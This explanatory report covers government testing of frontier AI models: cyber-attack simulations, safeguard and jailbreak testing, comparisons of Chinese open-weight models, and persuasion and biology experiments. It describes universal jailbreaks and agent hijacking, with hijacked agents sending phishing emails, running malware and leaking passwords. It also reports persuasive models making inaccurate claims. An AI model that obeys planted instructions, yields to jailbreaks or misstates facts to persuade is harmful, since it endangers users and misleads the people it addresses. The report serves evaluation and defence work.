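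Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether a model would escape notice. Ghanem had found this weakness, among others, in the old puzzles, and Zero Energy still had part of it despite being much more realistic. Its network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since more time or better tools might have brought out more ability. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with a larger budget or different prompts.

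AISI said that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level in the company's safety framework. One way a model can reach that level is by being able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy may not count as well defended, because the models had a head start and faced no defenders. But they did find and follow a route that AISI and its expert reviewers had not planned, which supports the part of the definition about devising a new kind of attack.

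### Safeguards

The risk from a public model also depends on its safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and often add a second system that monitors conversations. AISI's staff test these safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a way around them that works for many different harmful requests, and they record how long an expert needs to find one.

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but finding one was taking longer. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse requests rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, about 40 times as long. AISI attributes such improvements to additional layers of protection, including closer monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses.

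The forty-fold figure compares only two systems in one of the best-protected subjects. The expert used an already public weakness in the first test but needed a new attack in the second, so part of the gain may reflect one company's failure to fix a known problem. In other subjects and on other companies' models, the same staff often got past the safeguards much faster, and sometimes received answers to harmful requests without using any trick.

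More capable models weren't reliably better protected against attack. Using data from a public competition, AISI and the company Gray Swan AI found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack. The effort a developer put into its defences appeared to matter much more.

In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do an expert's work, the number of hours an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards becomes a less useful measure of protection. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 that spring, it got past the safeguards in about six hours, and the model then answered every harmful prompt the examiners had prepared, according to Digital Today.

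OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by almost four-fifths. OpenAI chose the attacks, however, and a refusal rate over a fixed set does not show what AISI measures, which is how long a determined expert would need to find a new attack.

In October 2026 AISI tested whether developers of open-weight protein models, which users can modify, could prevent misuse by removing dangerous material from the training data. The filtering removed the harmful ability and left useful ones intact, but further training could restore the harmful ability.

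### The joint tests of 2024

Testing models before release predates all of these results. AISI said in February 2024 that it had begun such testing. In April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes published two joint evaluations that year, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

The institutes tested both models before release but published the results only afterwards. Anthropic released its model on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. The dates for o1 were 5 and 18 December. The companies could have used the findings to decide whether and how to release the models, but outsiders saw them too late to object before release.

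The two institutes continued to cooperate after both changed their names. In July 2026 they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which concerns a Chinese open-weight model.

### What the tests have changed

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that AISI's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems and help companies "make risk‑aware deployment decisions", but it does not name a flaw that a company fixed or a release that a company postponed. The Trends Report does not name the models whose safeguards improved, so readers can't match the improvements to particular tests.

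Good evidence that a government test led a company to make a change would include a specific finding, a change that followed it, and some reason to think the company would not have made the change anyway. Few cases come close to having all three.

The clearest example of tests leading to changes concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI's staff had found two security flaws in it that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had launched the product that July, so it probably fixed these flaws after release. It also said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. The company itself connected the findings to the changes, and it had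 no obvious reason to invent flaws in its own product.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a version of the model before release and that the company had then launched it with tighter safeguards on high-risk cyber requests. This doesn't establish that the tests led to the tighter safeguards. AISI ran its tests from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. Four days would be enough to adjust a threshold or restrict access, but hardly enough to design new safeguards.

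OpenAI had also reached a similar judgement itself. Before releasing the first Astra model, it announced that the results of its preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, and that it had therefore stepped up testing of its safeguards. AISI's later findings confirmed the company's rating. Outside confirmation is useful because a company has a commercial interest in a lower rating, but it does not show that AISI's tests changed the decision.

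Delays are the hardest effect to establish. A company that postponed a model because of AISI's findings might not want to say so, and neither might AISI, which depends on the company's goodwill. The timing of GPT-6.2 Astra gives no sign of a delay.

The influence on public advice is better documented. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which refers to the test and tells organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the practical advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours. It will take more than a few days to find out how many organisations have followed that advice.

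The Decoder reported that the NCSC had also issued international warnings after the jump in models' cyber ability that April. Such advice does not depend on a developer's cooperation, because a hospital or water company can close an unnecessary internet connection whether or not OpenAI changes its model.

In a two-week exercise in 2026, AISI's engineers also had several frontier models look for configuration errors in a copy of the institute's own research platform. AISI reported that several real problems were found and fixed.

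## Government comparisons of Chinese and open-weight models

Governments can test open-weight models without any company's permission, and many of the strongest ones come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published detailed comparisons of these models with American ones. Critics accuse it of using the comparisons to promote American products.

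### Testing a downloaded model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how the centre's staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and ran it on cloud servers they controlled. Z.ai could not see the questions or change the model during testing. To check that they had set it up correctly, the staff first reproduced Z.ai's own results on two public tests.

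Other examiners can run the same open-weight model files, if they can afford the chips. The nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Old results are harder to check for closed models, because a company can update or withdraw them.

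A downloaded model may behave differently from the version that Z.ai offers online, where the company can add its own filters. CAISI warned that tests of the online service might give different results, especially on security.

Examiners also have to wait for the developer to publish the weights before they can run a model on their own servers without the company's help. When AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was available but its weights were not, and the way it was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests. Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, during two weeks of safety tests with chosen security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

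### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI began with DeepSeek, whose R1 model had spread quickly since January 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the staff compared R1, an updated version called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The staff used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, some public and some private.

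The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. CAISI included many of these scores in a later evaluation, and the table gives six of them as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
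| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statement that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" was true of hacking, but in general knowledge the gap was about one point. DeepSeek's V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on four of these six benchmarks.

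CAISI found that one American model was 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use if it needs more tokens. For example, if its price per token is half as much but it needs three times as many tokens, the same task costs 50% more.

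The widest gaps were in security. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for a user. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow these instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

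CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates for DeepSeek's V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The fourfold difference is large partly because the American rates are low.

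### From Kimi K2 to GLM-5.2

In December 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it called the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. This time CAISI reported the political results by language. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so English-only testing would have missed most of the agreement. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures are not comparable with those for DeepSeek.

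The next evaluation reversed the finding on cost. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI also estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

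CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, which tests how well a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. PortBench is private, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on its tasks. On ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%.

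GLM-5.2 did much better on security than the DeepSeek models had. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It withstood automatically generated attacks longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. However, it never refused to develop exploits when the request stated no malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

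These refusal tests measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. A user who has downloaded the weights can remove the model's tendency to refuse. The comparison favours closed models in one respect, because CAISI tested them with their developers' extra filters on and added none to the Chinese models. This setup matches what users get, but it doesn't isolate how well each company trained its model to refuse.

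### Turning scores into months

Since the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI has combined its benchmarks using item response theory, a method developed for human tests. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. This makes it possible to compare models that took partly different tests. On CAISI's scale, the chance that a model with ability a solves a task of difficulty d is:

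chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a) / 400))

A model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

To convert points into months, examiners check when the best American models reached the same ability. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. If the American frontier rose steadily from 800 to 1,260 points in that time, it gained nearly 60 points a month. An extra 115 points for V4 Pro would then have shortened its estimated lag by two months, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

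Brand and Lambert (2026) argue in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three of the nine benchmarks account for V4 Pro's large deficit. CAISI's scores support this claim. V4 Pro matched or slightly beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics, but scored 14 to 17 points lower on hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, so the single reasoning test counts as much as all the mathematics tests together. It also ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and estimated the overall score.

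Giving hard benchmarks a lot of weight makes sense because easier ones leave little room for a better model to show its advantage. In mathematics, for example, all the models in CAISI's table scored at least 90%. Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI gave the models a simple set of tools instead of the coding software that developers train them to use. Lambert thinks the true gap is larger than Brand does. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own combined index, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

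Part of the apparent progress between the Chinese models V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 is probably due to CAISI's change of benchmarks. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 from the GLM-5.2 assessment and added ExploitBench. Among the benchmarks used for both models, GLM-5.2 scored 7 points higher on hacking puzzles, and no other score differed by much more than 2 points. Yet CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was comparable to a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

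### The British results

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares open models with closed ones, regardless of where they were developed. AISI staff gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks, then looked for earlier closed models with a similar success rate. They also ran the models on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. The table shows AISI's results beside CAISI's.

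| Open-weight model | Tested by | What they measured | Closest earlier model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber ability | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
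| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI concluded that recent open models match closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones doesn't fit that range, because V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier. AISI has not published the 2025 tests either, so outsiders can't check how much the gap has narrowed.

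The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, although they used different tasks. They seem to disagree about the trend, since Brand and Lambert read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, while AISI found a shrinking one. The findings cover different subjects, which may partly explain the difference. They can also both be right if one measures the gap in points and the other in months. For example, if the frontier sped up from 30 to 60 points a month while the lag fell from eight months to six, the gap in ability would grow from 240 points to 360.

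Open models lagged further behind closed models on The Last Ones than on short tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open models generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI is more cautious because it had only a few simulated networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

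How far Kimi K3 lags behind closed models depends heavily on how lag is defined. *How far behind are open models?* measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass a given score. By that method, K3 was about three months behind on The Last Ones, completing the simulation in July 2026 after Mythos Preview first did so in April. But K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts. According to NIST, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. TechInformed adds that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3 was less than halfway to finishing in a typical attempt. On ExploitBench, K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose on the target, while the leading models did so in about half of the tasks.

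AISI found a much larger cost advantage for V4 Pro than CAISI did. On tasks that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI had compared V4 Pro with a small, cheap American model, and that comparison is fairer for a buyer who wants the best value. AISI's comparison is more useful for estimating how much an attacker would save by switching from an older frontier model.

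### The dispute over framing

Lutnick presented the 2025 report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST lists helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards among the centre's official tasks. Hartford called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes models without built-in refusals and so has a stake in the argument.

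Hartford complains that the report blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and a downloaded model, which does not have to send data anywhere. This is a fair objection to general warnings about national security, and the report contained no evidence of spyware or a backdoor. But the objection does not apply to the finding on hijacking, because an attacker can plant instructions in an email no matter where the model runs.

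Hartford also wrote, incorrectly, that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models. The comparison included gpt-oss, but a single American open-weight model is too few to separate the effects of open weights from those of Chinese development. GLM-5.2's later resistance to hijacking suggests that neither open weights nor Chinese development makes a model easy to hijack. Hartford's criticism about political content is better supported. CAISI looked for Chinese government narratives but not American ones, so its results cannot show which country's models are more politically biased overall.

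CAISI's published methods address some of the criticism. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives scores with error margins, describes each benchmark and lists the settings. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. Outsiders can rerun the public tests, though not the private ones. Some findings also favored the Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The case for political bias is therefore stronger for the choice of questions and Lutnick's wording than for the scores.

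Right after the 2025 report came out, Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped it would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. By November 2026 the argument in Congress had changed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that low cost and near-frontier performance were driving the adoption of Chinese models, and that America had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price buyers wanted. It also warned that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

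The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) translates the proposal into Chinese, and its introduction calls such security threats a pretext for suppressing China. The deadline would be hard to meet even without the reported halt to CAISI's public reports. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and the two institutes took a week to publish a few cyber results on Kimi K3.

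## Experiments and surveys with people

A model may write excellent instructions that a beginner cannot follow, or a poor argument that changes a reader's mind anyway. A capability test would miss both, so examiners also compare people who use a model with people who don't, assigning volunteers to the two groups at random. If the groups are large, they should be alike in everything else, and the model should account for any clear difference in their average results. AISI has used this method on a large scale to study political persuasion.

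### The persuasion experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a team from AISI and four universities, recruited 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Science* published their study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in December 2025.

Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, then chatted with an AI model that argued for a fixed position before rating the statements again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and randomly assigned the model and its strategy, such as telling stories or citing evidence. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

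In the average condition, the conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's position. The researchers also measured how much different changes added.

| What the researchers compared | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 and a 200-word message that it had written | 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o and one about seven months older | 3.5 |
| Open-weight models with and without a second model that picked the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
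| An instruction to use facts and evidence, and one just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A model trained with ten times as much computing power and a smaller one | 1.6 |
| Models with and without information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personal information made little difference here, although many people fear that AI will win voters over by tailoring its arguments to each of them. The result for the second model is more worrying, because with its help a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group without much money might therefore be able to build something similar, but it would still have needed help from a large company, because the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o.

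### More claims, less accuracy

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. This is weaker evidence than the results in the table, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims. For example, an instruction to use evidence may also change a model's tone, which could itself affect persuasion.

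The researchers used an AI model with web search to check whether 466,769 of the claims were true. On a sample of 198 messages, its accuracy scores were close to those of two professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but this share fell when models tried harder to persuade. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

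Being false doesn't seem to make a claim more persuasive. When researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that keeps adding facts may run out of reliable ones.

### AI against debaters

A later set of experiments came closer to showing why the number of claims matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for the same positions in typed conversations, without telling participants which they were talking to. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by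 4.6 points more.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters still finished about 4 points behind.

The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Speed and length therefore explain most or all of the AI's advantage, although shorter messages also differ in other ways.

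The experiment's rules may have widened the gap. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could pass off AI text as their own. A real campaigner can paste in prepared answers, which would somewhat reduce the difference in speed.

The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. If readers cannot notice false claims, the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend mainly on the companies that build it and the people who use it to persuade.

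Outsiders can rerun the statistics but cannot check most of the conversations, because AISI's policy forbids sharing the transcripts. These often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. The researchers published 24 examples.

### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, because changing a survey answer has no consequences for the participant. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, talking with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

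The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of the eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Signing rose mainly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who did not.

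The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on actions, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. With eight, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. The poor result for information is better evidence that an examiner who ranks models by how much they change opinions may wrongly rank their effects on actions.

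In the experiments with human persuaders, AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a fundraiser. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. But giving away a £1 bonus is easier than setting up a monthly payment, and the experiment tested only typed appeals.

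### What remains after a few months

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In the later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

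A single conversation therefore has a small lasting effect. The experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, so they provide little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot every day.

A bigger obstacle to applying the results to an election is that the participants were paid. They had signed up for a study and had a reason to keep reading, while a voter can ignore a campaign's message. If only one in 50 people a campaign contacted stayed for a full conversation, and it moved them by 9.4 points, the average shift across everyone contacted would be about 0.2 points. A campaign would gain more influence by finding more people willing to talk than by using a slightly more persuasive model.

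In December 2025 AISI wrote that there was little evidence of anyone using such systems maliciously to persuade people at scale. The 2026 paper on debaters cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Data on how many people reply, and how long they keep replying, would be more useful than another laboratory estimate of persuasion.

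### Whether models help beginners in biology

For biological misuse, examiners want to know whether a model lets people do something they could not do with a search engine. In an AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure in virology, some using frontier models and others using only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

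Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 4.7 does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54%. If only 2% had succeeded with the internet, the same ratio would imply about 9% with a model, which would be a much smaller practical concern.

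Laboratory work also requires more than written instructions. AISI reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Diligence may explain the second finding, since diligent people probably ask more questions and also work more carefully.

In a randomised trial run outside government, researchers tested how 153 novices performed laboratory work over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, giving some of them AI models and others only the internet (METR, 2026). By then, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

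If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent roughly four and five people. With so few successes, the 95% range for the difference runs from about 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The AI group also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial is good evidence against a large effect on beginners, but not against a modest one.

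Novices gain more from models when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that models substantially helped novices with work previously reserved for trained practitioners. This fits AISI's result on written instructions. A model can supply knowledge quickly, but a beginner still has to learn to handle equipment and notice when something has gone wrong.

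The laboratory trial also tested models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. An eight-week trial, plus recruitment and analysis, takes too long to inform most decisions about releasing a model. It can still show examiners how far to trust their quicker tests. In this case, high scores on questions did not translate into finished laboratory work.

### Emotional support from chatbots

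AISI also studies unintended effects. In its survey of 2,028 people in the UK, AISI found that 33% had used AI models for "emotional purposes" in the previous year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The summary of its Trends Report rounds the 33% up to "over a third of UK citizens" and describes the use as emotional support or social interaction. That category covers more than turning to a chatbot in distress, and the 33% includes people who did it only once. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 33% would be about 2 percentage points.

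In a later survey, Enock and Margetts found a similar figure among regular users of language models, 31% of whom used them for personal and emotional support (*Large Language Models in the UK*, Oxford Internet Institute, July 2026). If half of all adults were regular users, that would be only about 16% of adults, plus any occasional users who did the same. Because the two surveys cover different groups, they cannot show whether the habit is growing.

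Surveys also cannot show whether these conversations do people good, because lonely people may be more likely to start them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment that avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to different kinds of AI. A model that tried to build a relationship with its user lifted people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 points more than one that avoided doing so. After a month, the groups showed no discernible difference in emotional or social health.

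People who discussed emotional issues with AI for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 48th percentile. This comparison does not establish that emotional conversations with AI are worse than having none.

### Children and their feeds

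A randomised experiment could also provide the causal evidence missing from the European Commission's publications on addictive design. Ofcom's survey and app-use records cannot provide it because they do not show what the same children would have done with a different feed.

If a service lets users turn autoplay off, a regulator could run the experiment without the company's help. It could recruit families, ask a random half to turn autoplay off, and record how long the children used the app at night. Researchers could ethically give some children a safer feed, though not a more harmful one.

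Detecting a small effect is difficult because it requires many families. If children's nightly use has a standard deviation of 60 minutes and turning autoplay off cuts it by 5 minutes on average, the regulator would need about 2,260 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 700 children in total, it could reliably detect only a cut of about 13 minutes or more.

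## How tests of AI models can mislead or go wrong

A test can miss a real ability in a model, much as a small trial can miss a real effect on people. Examiners can also credit a model with an ability it does not have. AISI published evidence of both problems in July 2026. Late that month, agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people outside the institute.

### Budgets that are too small

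Examiners limit how many tokens a model can use because long runs cost money. Until late 2025 the limit rarely changed the result of a cyber test, since most models soon got stuck. Newer models can keep making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests in which AISI and the testing company Irregular each gave models much higher token limits than usual on their own private tasks. The recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

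Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so two more doublings, to 200 million tokens, would raise the rate to about 41%.

A fixed token limit distorts the results of long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) explains that longer tasks need more tokens, so the limit cuts them off first. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Every model would have failed under the 2.5 million limit that AISI had used for its short cyber tasks.

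The token limit also affects how long a task models seem able to complete. In July AISI used a stricter version of METR's measure, which required an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the measured task length from about 2 hours to about 14.

The budget even affects how fast progress appears to be. With the smaller budget, AISI had estimated that task length was doubling every 4.7 months. With the larger budget, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. If the doubling time had been 4.7 months, a trend that much steeper would double task length every 2.9 months, making tasks 17 times as long after a year instead of 6 times.

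More tokens do not help on every test. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

Irregular has proposed choosing the token limit that gives the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If the limit is too low, successes are rare and each one costs more, while if it is too high, examiners pay to prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest-cost limit is a reasonable guess at what a criminal would spend, though a hostile state might spend far more.

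*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends publishing a curve of success against computing budget, along with the rules of the test, instead of a single score. A curve that levels off can still mislead, because the rules may have kept the model from using the extra tokens. According to MLex's summary of AISI's briefing, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), tests with small computing budgets could distort decisions about whether to release a model.

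### What a failure shows

An examiner who sees a model complete a task honestly knows that it can do so. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might succeed next time. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails 20 independent attempts in a row is:

chance of 20 failures = (1 − p)²⁰

The chance of 20 failures in a row falls to 5% when the true success rate, p, is about 0.14. After 20 failures, an examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 14%. With the ten attempts that AISI normally makes, the figure is 26%. Even with a 14% chance per attempt, an attacker would probably succeed within five attempts.

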